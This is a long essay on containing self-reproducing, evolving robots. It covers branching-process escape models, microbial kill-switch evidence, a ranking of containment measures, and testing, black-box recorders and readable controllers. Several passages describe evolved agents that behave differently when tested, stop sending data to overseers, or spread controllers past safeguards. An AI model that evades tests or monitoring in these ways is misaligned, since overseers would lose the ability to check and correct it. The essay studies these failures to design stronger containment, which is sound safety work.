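In *Combining Conflicting Environmental and Task Requirements in Evolutionary Robotics*, Haasdijk (2015) made survival and the task conflict by poisoning the pucks. Each puck collected shortened a robot's remaining life by a fixed share, from 2% to 50% in different experiments. When the eggs selected parents at random, the robots evolved to avoid poisonous pucks. When the eggs selected parents by puck count, active robots collected pucks at almost the same rate as without poison, for poison levels of up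 to 20%. Even when each puck halved a robot's remaining life, these populations collected far more than those without a task. Based on how closely offspring numbers followed each kind of behaviour, Haasdijk found that the task exerted stronger selection than the environment at every poison level, though only slightly at 50%.

This is the best evidence here that a score can carry a human purpose even when the environment selects against it. It also means that people can breed robots that wear themselves out for the job, which may be what they want. The result depended on the relative strength of the two kinds of selection, and a harsher environment could reverse it. It also depended on parts of the system that could not evolve. The genotype contained only the settings of the neural network that drove the wheels. The puck counter and the rule eggs used to choose mates were fixed in the program,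 so no robot could evolve to exaggerate its count or to prefer mates that collected few pucks. The mating preference in Eiben's planetary colony would need the same protection.

The 2014 experiments also show how a population can abandon one of several jobs. People wanted both red and green pucks collected, but when the researchers made robots slower if they collected a mixture, most populations ended up collecting almost nothing but one colour. An exchange rate countered this by giving more weight to pucks of the scarcer colour in an egg's records. It kept both jobs going under moderate pressure to specialise. Without that pressure, it did so even when a green puck was worth 100 times as much as a red one. Under very strong pressure, populations mostly settled on one colour despite the exchange rate.

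### When copying is part of what evolves

In these experiments a program did the copying. In *How the Symbol Grounding of Living Organisms Can Be Realized in Artificial Agents* (2015), J. H. van Hateren asks what would happen to an assigned goal if the machines reproduced by themselves. Van Hateren starts from a theory that living things carry an internal estimate of their own reproductive success and change more when it is low than when it is high. In this theory, all their other goals serve reproduction. An animal moves fast because speed helped its ancestors reproduce, and its descendants can give up speed if something else works better.

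Engineers might give a robot a goal other than reproduction, such as moving fast. But the internal measure of that goal is part of the robot, so it can change like any other part. Variants whose goal fits reproduction better leave more descendants, and over generations the assigned goal turns into the goal of reproducing. Van Hateren expects this to be slow in simple agents and much faster in intelligent ones, which must be able to revise their goals within a lifetime. Preventing it would require isolating the goal from everything that evolves or learns, and van Hateren thinks it is unclear whether anyone could maintain that isolation.

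The argument is theoretical, and no experiment has followed an assigned goal through such a change. Van Hateren allows that the goal can hold if people control all reproduction, as they do with farm animals, although intelligent agents might resist. This exception covers most of evolutionary robotics. If the score decides which robots reproduce, a robot reproduces by doing the task, and the population has no separate goal to drift towards.

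An experiment with self-copying programs shows some of what happens without that control. In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) filled a simulated world with 524,288 random programs of 32 bytes each. They supplied no copying command. When two programs met, they ran as one, and a program reproduced if the combined code happened to write it over the other. Each program also had the task of computing a particular polynomial. Success raised a program's chance of meeting another from 30% to as much as 100%, but did not copy the program.

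The first programs to copy themselves needed all 32 bytes to do it, which left no room for mathematics. As they spread, they displaced programs that could do the task, so the number of solved tasks fell. Later, a more compact way of copying took over, which left room for both copying and mathematics. This happened even without rewards for the task, but more slowly. When the researchers removed the instruction that this method used, the populations evolved another method. They did so consistently with task rewards, but without them the change was still incomplete after ten million rounds. Rewarding the task had changed how the programs reproduced, although nobody had set out to select for that. A penalty for long calculations also had a side effect. In a minority of runs, some programs came to behave differently in the test than they did elsewhere.

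Cicala and colleagues also ran a version in which the system did the copying, as a factory would, and that version solved more of the harder tasks. This supports not letting robots control their own reproduction, for performance as well as safety. The rest of the result concerns software. A robot body's genotype contains no copying machinery that selection could reshape, but control code that spreads between robots might.

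The experiment also showed that a score can describe exactly what people want and still not lead a population there. When the whole population worked on a single hard polynomial, it made little progress, and giving partial credit for near misses did not help. Dividing the same number of programs among 32 polynomials, with occasional exchanges, worked far better because solutions to easy problems became the starting point for hard ones.

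### What a constraint can guarantee

A hard constraint can guarantee that no robot becomes a parent without passing a certain test, provided that the test applies to every candidate and that the robots cannot change the test or the rule for choosing parents. The experiments in *Hyperagents* (2026), in which software agents rewrite themselves and their own method of rewriting, mostly met the second condition. The rule for choosing parents was fixed and the agents could not change it, except in a preliminary attempt to let the system improve it.

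A fitness measure gives the strongest guarantee for physical quantities. Any working scale will show that a robot is too heavy, however the robot behaves. But a test can only sample how careful a robot is around children or birds, and the robot may pass for reasons that don't hold outside the test. *Self-evolving Embodied AI* (2026) calls for evolved behaviour to respect limits on collisions, motor forces and energy, and for safety checks before any change to a robot's body. Limits on motor force and energy are fairly easy to verify, but a test without collisions is weaker evidence that the robot will avoid them on a crowded street.

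A penalty guarantees less, because it makes a behaviour decline only while the expected loss is greater than the gain, and both can change as the robots evolve. If the price of scrap rises, or thieves lead the city's inspectors to look elsewhere, a penalty that worked last year may stop working even though the formula hasn't changed.

No constraint on parents prevents a harmful robot from being born. If one newborn in a thousand has a mutation that makes it strip cars, a factory that makes 730 robots a year will produce about seven such robots in a decade, even if none of them ever has offspring. Preventing even the first stripped car requires testing newborns before releasing them.

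All of this assumes that robots can leave descendants only by passing the test. A robot that could get itself copied somewhere else could fail the test and still leave descendants.

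## Does containment hold under selection?

Containment is meant to stop robots from reproducing except in the one way that people control. If machines don't evolve, a barrier that sometimes fails is a problem that doesn't grow. If one car in a hundred rolls out of a badly fenced car park, next year's cars will be no better at rolling out. Evolving robots, however, could change in ways that get round a safeguard, and Eiben and colleagues draw the same contrast with cars in their 2021 paper.

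A containment measure that works only partly favours the variants it stops least. Suppose people send a shutdown signal to robots that are reproducing without permission. The signal disables 99% of ordinary robots, but only 90% of those with an inherited trait that weakens their reception. If 1% of the robots have the trait before the first signal, about 9% of the survivors have it. If the survivors reproduce after each signal and their offspring resemble them, about half of the robots have the trait after a second signal and 91% after a third. A fourth signal would disable only about 91% of the population, compared with about 99% for the first.

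Selection for escape requires that the robots that get past a barrier survive and reproduce, and that their offspring inherit the traits that got them past it. If a robot climbs a fence into a forest where it cannot reproduce, the robot is lost, but its escape does not contribute to this selection.

### How likely is a lasting escape?

A simple calculation shows how the danger depends on reproduction outside the centre. Let R be the mean number of offspring that a robot has there. If R is above 1, the population outside tends to grow, and if R is below 1 it eventually dies out. With an R of 0.5, a robot that strays from the centre has on average half a child, a quarter of a grandchild, and so on. The expected number of further births is

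R + R² + R³ + … = R / (1 − R)

which comes to 1 when R is 0.5. A thousand strays a year would lead to about a thousand births a year, and each line would die out if nothing changed.

Now suppose that one birth in 10,000 carries an inherited change that raises R to 1.5. Even this line may die out, since its first member may break down before it reproduces. If offspring numbers follow a Poisson distribution, the probability q that the line dies out satisfies

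q = exp(−1.5 × (1 − q))

because the line dies out only if the line of every offspring does. The solution is about 0.42, so the line survives with probability of about 0.58. A thousand births a year would then start 1,000 × 0.0001 × 0.58 = 0.058 surviving lines a year on average. The chance of at least one lasting escape is about 6% a year, or 44% over ten years.

These numbers are illustrative and don't estimate the risk for any real robot. The calculation treats every stray as independent, allows inherited change only at birth, and assumes that a single change is enough. It also assumes that the escaped line never runs short of parts and that nobody removes it. A surviving line would take about 16 generations to reach a thousand robots, or about 16 months at a month per generation, so people might well find it before then. A thousand strays is also more than the 730 robots that one factory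 could build in a year by Eiben's figures. If 1% of those 730 strayed, the yearly chance of a lasting escape would be about 0.04%.

The calculation is a simple case of a published theory. In *Evolutionary dynamics of escape from biomedical intervention*, Iwasa, Michor and Nowak (2003) asked how likely a population of viruses, bacteria, cancer cells or pests is to produce mutants that escape a treatment that could wipe it out. They used multi-type branching processes, which follow independent lineages and let each type of individual reproduce at its own rate. R/(1 − R) also appears in a cancer example that Greener's *A Deadly Selection* adapts from their work. In *Dynamics of escape mutants*, Serra and Haccou (2007) used the same kind of model to calculate how long escape takes in populations that would otherwise die out. In the robot example, the average wait for a surviving line is about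 17 years, though one could start in the first year.

Escape becomes much more likely as R for ordinary strays approaches 1. *Emergence failure of early epidemics* (Breban, 2024) found this for diseases that spread poorly among people until they mutate. The original strain's R mattered more than the mutation rate or the mutant's ability to spread. In the robot example, halving the mutation rate cuts the yearly chance of escape to about 3%, while halving R to 0.25 cuts it to about 2%. Raising R to 0.9 would increase it to about 41%, because each stray would then lead to nine further births. Collecting strays quickly, or leaving them nothing to build with, therefore helps more than making mutations rarer.

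The result also depends on details that nobody knows for robots. In Breban's model, infected people can transmit the disease or recover at any moment, which makes offspring numbers more uneven than in a Poisson distribution. A mutant with an R of 1.5 then has only a one in three chance of surviving, and the yearly chance falls to about 3%. But the disease in Breban's model can also mutate inside the first person infected. If a stray robot could change after leaving the centre and pass the change on, the chance in the original example would roughly double.

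### Barriers that fail separately

A second barrier makes escape much less likely if it fails independently of the first. Suppose escape needs two different changes, each with a chance of one in 10,000 per birth, and either change alone leaves R at 0.5. The yearly chance of a lasting escape then falls from about 6% to about one in 57,000. *Building pyramids against the evolutionary emergence of pathogens* uses similar reasoning for viruses that attack bacteria, where the chance of acquiring two independent escape mutations is roughly the product of their separate chances. But if a single change defeats both barriers and is as common as the others, the yearly chance for the robots returns to about 6%.

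Bozic, Reiter and colleagues (2013), in *Evolutionary dynamics of cancer in response to targeted combination therapy*, found the same pattern in a model of cancer drugs, which they applied to 22 patients whose tumours they had measured. In the model, treatment with one drug failed in every patient. Two drugs together were also not expected to cure anyone if any single mutation could protect a cell against both. If no such mutation existed, the calculated risk that two drugs would fail ranged from 0.1% for the patient with the fewest cancer cells to 28% for the patient with the most.

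Giving two drugs at the same time also worked much better than giving one after the other, presumably because cells can become resistant to drugs one at a time. This is a reason to have every barrier in place before the first robot leaves the centre, instead of adding a new one whenever an old one fails.

### What happened to safeguards in microbes

Nobody has measured how well containment works on self-reproducing robots that evolve, because none exist. The closest evidence comes from bacteria and yeast with genetic safeguards. Engineers want to use modified microbes as medicines or to clean up pollution without letting them spread. A microbial kill switch is a set of genes that kills the cell on a signal or when it leaves its intended surroundings, so it corresponds to a shutdown device in each robot rather than to closing a factory.

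Guidelines from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) recommend that fewer than one cell in 100 million should survive or pass on its engineered DNA. Moe-Behrens, Davis and Haynes (2013), in *Preparing synthetic biology for the world*, assume a density of 100 million cells per millilitre. At that density, a litre holds 100 billion cells, and a safeguard that just met the guideline would still leave about 1,000 of them alive.

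Selection works against a kill switch even before anyone uses it. According to *Genetically stable kill-switch using "demon and angel" expression construct of essential genes*, small amounts of toxin leak while the switch is off, so cells that lose the switch take over. A safety device that slowed a robot down or drained its battery would have the same weakness if robots inherited it.

Rottinghaus, Ferreiro and colleagues (2022), in *Genetically stable CRISPR-based kill switches for engineered microbes*, built a kill switch into a probiotic strain of the gut bacterium *E. coli*. A certain chemical triggers the cells to cut their own DNA. The best early versions left between one cell in 10,000 and one in 100,000 alive. Most survivors with a broken switch had a mutation affecting the same component. Putting four copies of that component into the genome cut survival tenfold, but the fourth copy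 added little because another component had become the main point of failure. After the team duplicated that component too and tuned the switch, fewer than one cell in 100 million survived.

That version relied on an antibiotic to keep the bacteria from losing part of the switch. A later version did not rely on the antibiotic and still killed efficiently after 28 days (224 generations) in the laboratory, although a small number of cells with broken switches had appeared after 112 generations.

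The switch did much worse in mice, which received the chemical in their drinking water. The population of an improved strain, which lacked several genes that raise the mutation rate in damaged cells, fell about 10,000-fold in a day. By 72 hours it had nearly recovered, and every sample the team tested had lost the switch. Adding a competitor, a matching strain without a working switch, solved the problem. When the mice received equal amounts of both strains, the one with the switch was undetectable in their droppings by 48 hours, and after eight days of treatment the team found a single colony of it in the gut. Authorised robots that occupied the charging points might lower R for strays in a similar way. But the competing bacteria stayed in the mice, so the method is useful only when the competitor is harmless.

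Gallagher, Patel and colleagues (2015), in *Multilayered genetic safeguards limit growth of microorganisms to defined environments*, combined safeguards in *E. coli* that made essential genes depend on synthetic chemicals with others that destroyed the cell's DNA. The table compares their results with those of two designs that make a cell depend on one unusual substance. The first is from *An engineered bacterium auxotrophic for an unnatural amino acid* (2015). The second is from *A modular toolkit for theophylline-dependent synthetic auxotrophs via riboswitch-gated essential genes* (2026) and includes 18 strains that need the drug theophylline.

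| Design | Measured escape |
|---|---|
| One safeguard | About 1 cell in a million |
| Two safeguards | About 1 in 22 million |
| Three safeguards | Fewer than 1 in 2 billion |
| Four safeguards | Fewer than 1 in 790 billion |
| Dependence on an unnatural amino acid | 1 per 71,000 cell divisions |
| Dependence on theophylline | Between 1 in 34,000 and 1 in 560,000, mostly at the limit of detection |
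| **NIH guideline** | **Fewer than 1 in 100 million** |

Adding safeguards helped only when they were independent. A strain with two essential genes under the same kind of control escaped as often as a strain with one, because a single mutation could release both. Strains escaped less often after Gallagher and colleagues added spare copies of the regulator and put the second gene under a different regulator.

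Even three safeguards were not always enough. When the team put about a billion cells of one strain with three safeguards into a litre of growth medium without the necessary chemicals, an escaped population appeared after 72 hours. The measured escape rate suggested that the original cells included no escaped mutants. Gallagher and colleagues think that some cells survived without multiplying, which gave the population time to overcome the safeguards one at a time. Another strain with three safeguards, one of which destroyed the cell's DNA, did not escape during the four-day test. The strain with four safeguards did not escape in two weeks. If cells that stop multiplying can still lead to an escape, a stray robot that has stopped reproducing may also be worth collecting, in case it starts again.

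Making an organism depend on a nutrient contains it only where the surroundings do not supply that nutrient. Engineers first used this safety measure in *E. coli* in 1977, according to *Auxotrophy to Xeno-DNA*. Gallagher and colleagues found that bacteria unable to make the vitamin biotin still grew in media based on blood and soil, while bacteria that needed synthetic chemicals did not. Stronger designs make several essential genes depend on an amino acid that is absent from nature. *Synthetic biology approaches to biological containment* describes a strain with six such genes, and *Genetic Code Expansion* reports that another strain, with three, had no detectable escapes.

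All of these rates depend on how researchers measure them. *Towards the development of a CRISPR-Cas9 based kill switch for Saccharomyces cerevisiae* (2026) identifies the lack of a standard method as a problem because it makes designs hard to compare. In *Biocontainment efficacy redefined* (2025), Bisson discusses experiments by Lamb and colleagues in which yeast escaped even with several copies of a kill switch, and an industrial strain escaped more often than a laboratory one. Lamb and colleagues consider the NIH threshold potentially arbitrary because the number of escapes depends on how long researchers wait for them. Bisson doubts that anyone can guarantee zero escape, but thinks such a guarantee may be unnecessary when the modified organism would do no harm.

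### Why robot bodies are easier to contain

Many of the mutations that let microbes escape worked by breaking a safeguard, which was enough because a bacterium already contains everything it needs to reproduce. A robot whose safeguards fail still lacks the factory, motors and chips needed to build another robot, and a mutation in its list of parts does not supply them. For robot bodies, R outside the centre is therefore zero at present, so the chance of a lasting escape in the model is also zero, however many robots stray.

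This is a stronger barrier than any of the microbial ones, though Eiben and colleagues expect better 3D printers to remove it eventually. It could weaken even without better printers, because the need for parts contains robots only where they cannot find parts themselves. They would find no processors in a rain forest, but a city has many discarded phones and appliances, much as soil and blood contain biotin. If people built robots that could dismantle and repair other robots, those robots might also reuse parts from broken ones. R would then depend on how many usable parts a robot could collect and assemble before it wore out. Requiring a special component that only the centre supplies and no common machine contains would be closer to requiring a synthetic nutrient.

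Slow manufacturing also helps containment. If one new robot in a million could get past a given safeguard, a factory that builds 730 robots a year would produce one about every 1,400 years. The same failure rate is far too high for bacteria under the NIH guideline, because a litre of culture would contain about 100,000 escaped cells.

### Why controllers are harder

A reproduction centre controls robots' bodies, so its quota, inspections and switch do not affect how their controllers evolve, and staff would not detect that evolution by counting the robots every day. Eiben and colleagues noted in 2011 that the birth and death of controllers can take place entirely on the robots' own processors.

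The same model applies, with R as the number of other robots that take up a controller before something replaces it. Suppose a controller starts on one robot, and the ratio of its copies to all other controllers grows by half at every round of exchange. It would run half of a fleet of 730 robots after about 16 rounds. At one round an hour, this would take less than a day, and the factory would build only one or two new bodies in that time.

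A safeguard also has to work against many more new controllers than new bodies. With Eiben's installation and testing times, 100 robots could try more than 120,000 controllers a day. If one in a million could get past a safeguard, one would turn up about every eight days. The safeguard might therefore fail against new controllers within two weeks, even if it would protect against new bodies for centuries.

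The NIH guideline applies to engineered DNA that passes to other organisms as well as to cells that survive. A containment rule for robots should likewise count an escape whenever an unapproved controller reaches another robot, even if every robot stays inside the fence.

Robots are easier to contain than bacteria in one respect. The genetic safeguards described above are part of the DNA that a microbe passes on, so they can mutate. Engineers can put a robot's safeguard on a separate chip that the controller cannot alter, and the chip can block any controller that lacks a valid signature. The chip would have to check every route by which a robot accepts code, because selection would favour controllers that spread by an unchecked route. But controllers could then evolve only as fast as somebody approved them, which would lose much of the speed that makes embodied evolution attractive.

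A runaway controller would still be limited to the robot bodies that already exist. It could make a fleet of robots ignore their operators or misuse their tools, but it could not lengthen their arms or build more robots.

### What each measure stops when another fails

The microbial evidence suggests judging each containment measure by what it would still do if another failed. The ranking below therefore places measures that work on their own above those that only make containment failure less likely or that selection can remove.

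| Rank and measure | What it still stops if another measure fails | What it cannot stop |
|---|---|---|
| **1. Control of essential parts** | If the centre loses control of building, new bodies stop when the available parts run out. | The spread of controllers |
| **2. Approval of controllers by a separate chip** | If robots escape or multiply, those with the chip still cannot take up unapproved code. | Growth in the number of robots |
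| **3. A stop device in each robot, outside the genotype** | If bodies or controllers spread without approval, it still stops every robot that has the device and receives the command. | Robots that it misses, whose descendants may be harder to stop |
| **4. The reproduction centre** | If controllers spread without approval, it still limits the number and design of new bodies. | Construction elsewhere, once the parts are available there |
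| **5. Enclosure and error correction** | If robots can reproduce outside, there are fewer strays and fewer inherited changes, so an escape is less likely to last. | A line that can already sustain itself outside |
| **6. Inherited safeguards, such as values in the genotype** | Very little for long. If the centre's tests fail, mutation can remove them, and selection will favour their loss if they are a burden. | Variants that have lost them |

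The reproduction centre and the control of parts are not fully independent safeguards, because both rely on complete robots being hard to make. A small machine that could make motors and chips would defeat both, just as one mutation could release both of the genes that shared a regulator. Separate organisations should run the two safeguards, because if one organisation ran both, a single careless or corrupt manager could release parts and authorise robots. If cheap machines could make every part, people would have to rely mainly on the approval chips and stop devices, and robots built elsewhere might have neither.

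## Can testing, monitoring and prediction keep up?

Most safeguards for evolving robots depend on someone noticing a problem. A reproduction centre can reject a dangerous newborn robot only if its tests reveal the danger, and a stop device does nothing until a person or a program decides to use it. People can test new robots before release, record what they do in use, or forecast what later generations will be like. All of this takes time, and the population keeps changing while it happens.

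### What a clean test record proves

Inspectors usually have to judge a newly built robot with an evolved controller by its behaviour, as Müller and colleagues argued of complex AI systems. A record without failures is then stronger evidence the more trials it covers.

Suppose a robot fails in a fraction p of trials, and each trial is independent of the others. The chance that it passes n trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, an inspector who wants 95% confidence looks for the failure rate at which a clean record would occur only 5% of the time:

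(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 trials without a failure, the inspector can be 95% confident only that the robot fails less than once in 100 trials. A robot that fails once in 1,000 trials would pass all 300 about 74% of the time. If 730 such robots each met the relevant situation ten times a day, they would fail about seven times a day between them.

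At Eiben's figure of one minute per test, 300 trials take five hours. If a factory takes twelve hours to build each body, one test bench can run 720 trials per robot, enough to show that failures are rarer than 1 in 240. Showing that they are rarer than 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000 trials, or about three weeks. A centre with 42 benches could do this without slowing the factory, but every robot would spend its first three weeks in testing, which would wear out some of its parts.

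Testing has to start again with each new design. A car maker can test one model thoroughly and then sell a million copies, but a newborn robot may differ from its parents in the feature that made them safe. Inspectors could give 300 different newborns one trial each and pool the results. If none failed, that would suggest an average failure rate among newborns below 1%. But one design in 200 could still fail every time, and the result would apply only to the generations that produced those newborns.

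The formula is also valid only if the trials resemble real use. Three hundred trials in an empty hall are weak evidence of how a robot behaves near children, and it is even less safe to assume that trials resemble real use when the robots evolve during testing.

### Organisms that behaved differently under test

Lehman and colleagues describe a population that adapted to the test itself. Charles Ofria was studying how digital organisms, which are self-copying programs, cope with high mutation rates. Organisms that performed certain tasks could run their code faster, and so copy themselves faster. Ofria wanted to exclude that advantage so he could study resistance to harmful mutations separately. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused, measured the mutant's copying rate in an isolated test environment, and deleted the mutant if it copied itself faster than its parent.

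Copying rates stayed level at first, then began to rise. Ofria found that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. The organisms had evolved not to copy themselves when they received those inputs, so they passed the test and then copied themselves quickly in the normal environment.

Ofria first tried drawing the test inputs from the same random distribution as the normal ones. This helped, but copying rates still rose. Some organisms now performed the tasks only some of the time, depending on the random inputs. An organism that did a task half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and the survivors could then benefit from the task. Ofria solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent and deleting, in real time, any organism that would otherwise have copied itself faster than its ancestors.

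These programs were far too simple to understand that they were being tested. The test decided which mutants survived, so it favoured any inherited response that led to a pass. A safety test at a reproduction centre would do the same. A test hall differs from a forest in its floor, lighting and temperature, and a controller that senses any of these differences could evolve to behave well only in the hall. A robot without sensors, such as those Lipson and Pollack built, receives no such information.

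The case is weak evidence of how soon this would happen in robots. Digital organisms copy themselves in a computer without needing a factory, and Ofria's test worked directly against the trait that natural selection favoured most. A centre that tests robots for safety would work against selection as strongly only if unsafe behaviour helped them reproduce. The danger is greater for controllers, which can evolve almost as quickly as Ofria's programs.

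Repeating the test would defeat robots that behave dangerously at random. Suppose that, without testing, a robot that always behaves dangerously would leave four times as many descendants as a safe robot, and one that does so half the time would leave 2.5 times as many. The second robot passes a single trial half the time, so on average it would still leave 1.25 times as many. With ten trials, only about one such robot in 1,000 would pass them all, and the trait would disappear. But no number of repetitions helps against a robot that behaves differently whenever it is in the test hall, so people also need to know what robots do outside it.

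### What a robot can record

People can record every robot's genotype and parents at birth. Eiben and colleagues point out that people can also log a robot's communications, actions, sensor inputs and internal processes, though this adds some computing overhead. Biologists who study wild animals, by contrast, may have to work out an animal's parents from blood or droppings, and cannot replay what it saw before it attacked.

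Eiben and colleagues also warn that robots might evolve to stop sharing this information, which they consider a more realistic route out of human control than reproduction outside the centre. Selection would favour robots that didn't send data if the data led people to remove robots, or just if sending it used up the battery. They suggest making a data recorder compulsory, like the flight recorder in an aircraft.

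Winfield and Jirotka (2017) proposed such a recorder for robots in general in *The case for an ethical black box*. It would continuously store sensor data and the robot's relevant internal states so that investigators could find out how and why an accident happened. In a draft standard by Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022), *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, the recorder stamps each record with the date and time and overwrites the oldest record when its memory is full. Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder cannot affect what the robot does.

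The standard requires the name and contact details of a person responsible for the robot. This would help with tracing, but that person may not understand the robot. Fields for sensor readings, motor commands and the robot's decisions are optional. There is no field for a genotype or parents, but manufacturers may add their own fields. An evolving robot would need at least one added field to identify the controller running at each moment.

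The one-way rule is especially valuable when controllers evolve, because a controller that could read or erase the recorder might evolve to do so. An evolved controller might still report decisions that do not match its actions, so the sensors and motors should send their data directly to the recorder. If a recorder produces no data, the centre could also treat this as a failed test and refuse to let that robot reproduce.

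A staged accident shows what happens when part of the record is missing. In *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024), volunteers acted out two incidents in a mock warehouse. In the first, a worker wearing a powered exoskeleton, a frame that strengthens the arms, scuffled with a colleague, who fell. Later, the device lost power while the wearer was lifting a box, which fell on him. Two volunteer investigators who had not seen the incidents interviewed the people involved and examined the recorder, which had stored twelve readings a second from the arms.

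All the readings dropped to zero at the moment of the second accident, so the investigators were confident that the power had failed. They could not establish whether the wearer had pushed his colleague. The recorder showed no arm movement at the time, but a fault had stopped it from storing the wearer's muscle signals. Among other things, the investigators recommended an alarm for failed sensors. The manufacturer's representative was there to explain how the exoskeleton worked, but there might be nobody who could explain an evolved robot.

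Recorders create privacy and security risks when robots work among people. The draft standard allows for camera images and sound recordings, which could be made in someone's home. *Embodied AI* (2025) recommends that future standards require black boxes in AI-driven robots, but notes that they would give attackers another way to steal data.

### Who would read the logs

If each of 730 robots stored twelve readings a second, as the exoskeleton did, the fleet would produce about 757 million readings a day, more than people could read. Supervising even one robot live is tiring, and *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026) gives this strain as one reason to keep complete logs, which engineers can study after a run. A program would therefore have to screen the readings first and pass unusual cases to people.

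*Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) describes how airlines and hospitals organise the human part of accident investigation. A safety team separate from daily operations investigates minor incidents and near misses, usually within days or weeks. National bodies investigate major accidents, which takes months or years. A reproduction centre could have a similar team, with an outside body for serious cases.

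Robot bodies evolve slowly enough that a local inquiry could finish before the next generation was complete, since a factory that builds two robots a day needs 50 days for a generation of 100. During a national inquiry lasting a year, the factory could build about seven generations, and the centre might have to stop breeding from the suspect lineage until the inquiry ended.

Controllers can change much faster than an inquiry can examine them. In the nine-robot experiment described below, each robot loaded a new controller every two minutes. At that rate, the group would load about 90,000 controllers during a two-week inquiry. The recorder would also soon lose the evidence. A flight recorder typically stores 17 to 25 hours of data and a car's recorder as little as 30 seconds, according to Winfield, Winkle and colleagues. The centre would therefore need to keep its own permanent archive of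 genotypes and controllers, which take up little space compared with video.

Learning from accidents is also in some tension with holding people to account. Winfield and Jirotka see the recorder as essential for establishing responsibility. But in aviation, Winfield, Winkle and colleagues explain, investigators may use what they collect only to improve safety, not to punish anyone, so that staff speak openly. Tracing requires that someone can answer for a robot, so a project would probably need a separate inquiry to establish who that is, with its own access to the family tree.

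Nguyen and colleagues found that research on humanoids that keep learning after delivery is gradually shifting the job of checking changes from people to "world models", programs that predict the results of an action. They also found that existing safeguards mostly don't cover changes to the body, and that no standard test exists for robots that keep changing. They suggest following a robot over time and measuring, among other things, how often an update makes a safety skill worse. A reproduction centre could calculate the same rate for births.

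### Controllers that people can read

A log is more useful if someone can understand the controller that produced it. Most evolved controllers are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on many numbers that mean little separately. Jones, Studley and colleagues, in *Evolving behaviour trees for swarm robotics*, point out that such controllers make it harder to predict what a swarm will do. They used behaviour trees instead. A behaviour tree is a branching set of checks and actions that a robot runs through many times a second, such as "if something blue is straight ahead, do this, and otherwise do that".

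The best evidence that this helps with tracing comes from *Onboard Evolution of Understandable Swarm Behaviors* (Jones, Winfield and colleagues, 2019). Nine small wheeled robots had to push a blue frisbee towards one end of a 2 by 1.5 metre arena. Each robot carried a computer powerful enough to simulate the whole swarm, and evolved its own population of 256 behaviour trees. The robots regularly broadcast their best trees to one another. Every two minutes, each robot began to use the best tree it had found so far.

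The researchers ran the experiment 20 times, for 16 minutes each. A generation took 12.2 seconds on average, and the swarm ran 3.9 million simulations in total. Even at that speed, the system logged the ancestry and simulated score of every tree that evolved.

Jones and colleagues then examined one successful tree, which had 134 nodes. A program removed every part that could never affect the robot's behaviour, leaving nine nodes. To check that the removal had not changed the behaviour, they simulated both versions and compared the logs.

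The short version of the tree was simple enough to explain. If the frisbee was not straight ahead, the robot circled anticlockwise until it saw something blue and then turned towards it. Once it faced the frisbee, it drove forward only if it was heading roughly in the desired direction. A single robot with this tree often pushed the frisbee round in a circle, but two robots kept each other on course. Once the researchers understood this, they adjusted four numbers in the tree by hand. In simulation, the swarm's average score rose from 0.27 to 0.30, and a single robot's roughly tripled.

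This is what tracing requires, since people who had not designed the controller came to understand it well enough to improve it. But they did this for only one tree, after the experiment had ended. Seven of the nine robots were running that tree, so reading it explained most of the swarm. A centre could likewise concentrate on its most common controllers, though it would then miss a dangerous one that was still rare. The researchers also couldn't tell directly from the tree that two robots would cooperate, and discovered this by simulating them together.

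People had also made the trees readable by choosing in advance which checks and actions they could contain. They put a fixed routine for avoiding collisions above the evolved part of every tree, where evolution could not remove it. Evolved designs are harder to read when evolution can use anything physically available. Adrian Thompson's evolved circuit, which worked only on its own chip, relied partly on components that were not connected to the main circuit, and it performed worse when he disabled them. Someone who studied only the wiring would not have known that the circuit relied on those components.

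Several newer methods aim for readable or verified controllers:

- **Readable programs:** In *Multimodal LLM-assisted Evolutionary Search for Programmatic Control Policies* (2025), language models write control programs with explanations in plain language, and an evolutionary search improves them. An explanation may be wrong about its own program, so an inspector would still have to read the code.
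- **Limited revisions:** *CoEvolve* (2026) describes humanoids that revise their own control code. Measured quantities, such as whether the load is stable, decide whether a step counts as successful. After a failure, the system may change only the strategy, the coordination or the numerical settings, which makes it easier to see what is different.
- **Proofs about behaviour trees:** *A formal implementation of Behavior Trees to act in robotics* (2025) presents a tool that translates any behaviour tree into a mathematical model, so that a computer can prove some of its properties. *BehaVerify* (2026) is another verification tool for such trees.
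- **Statistical checks:** *SMC-ES* (2026) evolves neural networks and checks them in large numbers of simulations. Cases in which a network breaks the specification guide further evolution. The method needs more computing than ordinary learning methods but performs about as well.

Automatic checks suit an evolving population because a computer can attempt them before the factory starts building a robot. Each new robot's controller still needs a new proof, just as it needs new trials. The proof is only as good as its model of the robot's surroundings. For example, a proof that a robot always stops before a wall may assume that the floor is dry. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), a survey, finds that methods which can handle more complex requirements are usually harder to scale up and rely on stronger assumptions about the environment.

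### How far ahead people can forecast

Testing and monitoring apply to robots that already exist. The simulations that Eiben and colleagues propose would be used to predict later generations, but some obstacles may be fundamental, because new behaviour arises when robots interact in changing surroundings that nobody knows completely. They hope the simulations can still be useful without being exact, as forecasts of weather and epidemics are.

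The comparison with epidemic forecasting works best for traits that already exist. Once people know how many infections each case causes, they can estimate how a disease will spread over the next few weeks. Similarly, a breeder who knows that robots with a certain habit leave 20% more offspring can calculate how common the habit will be in five generations. Forecasters are much worse at predicting when a new strain will appear and what it will be like. Predicting new traits matters more for robots, because a dangerous one may do harm before it becomes common.

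Weather forecasters also benefit from working with air and water, which obey the same laws every day, and they can compare each day's forecast with what happened. Forecasters at a factory that completes seven generations a year have only seven chances a year to learn from their mistakes.

The best-known evidence on whether evolution repeats itself comes from an experiment that the biologist Richard Lenski began in 1988. He started twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from the same ancestor and kept them in identical conditions, with a little glucose as food. The flasks also contained citrate, which *E. coli* normally cannot feed on when oxygen is present. All twelve populations predictably became better at growing in the flasks. Only one evolved to feed on citrate, and that took more than 30,000 generations.

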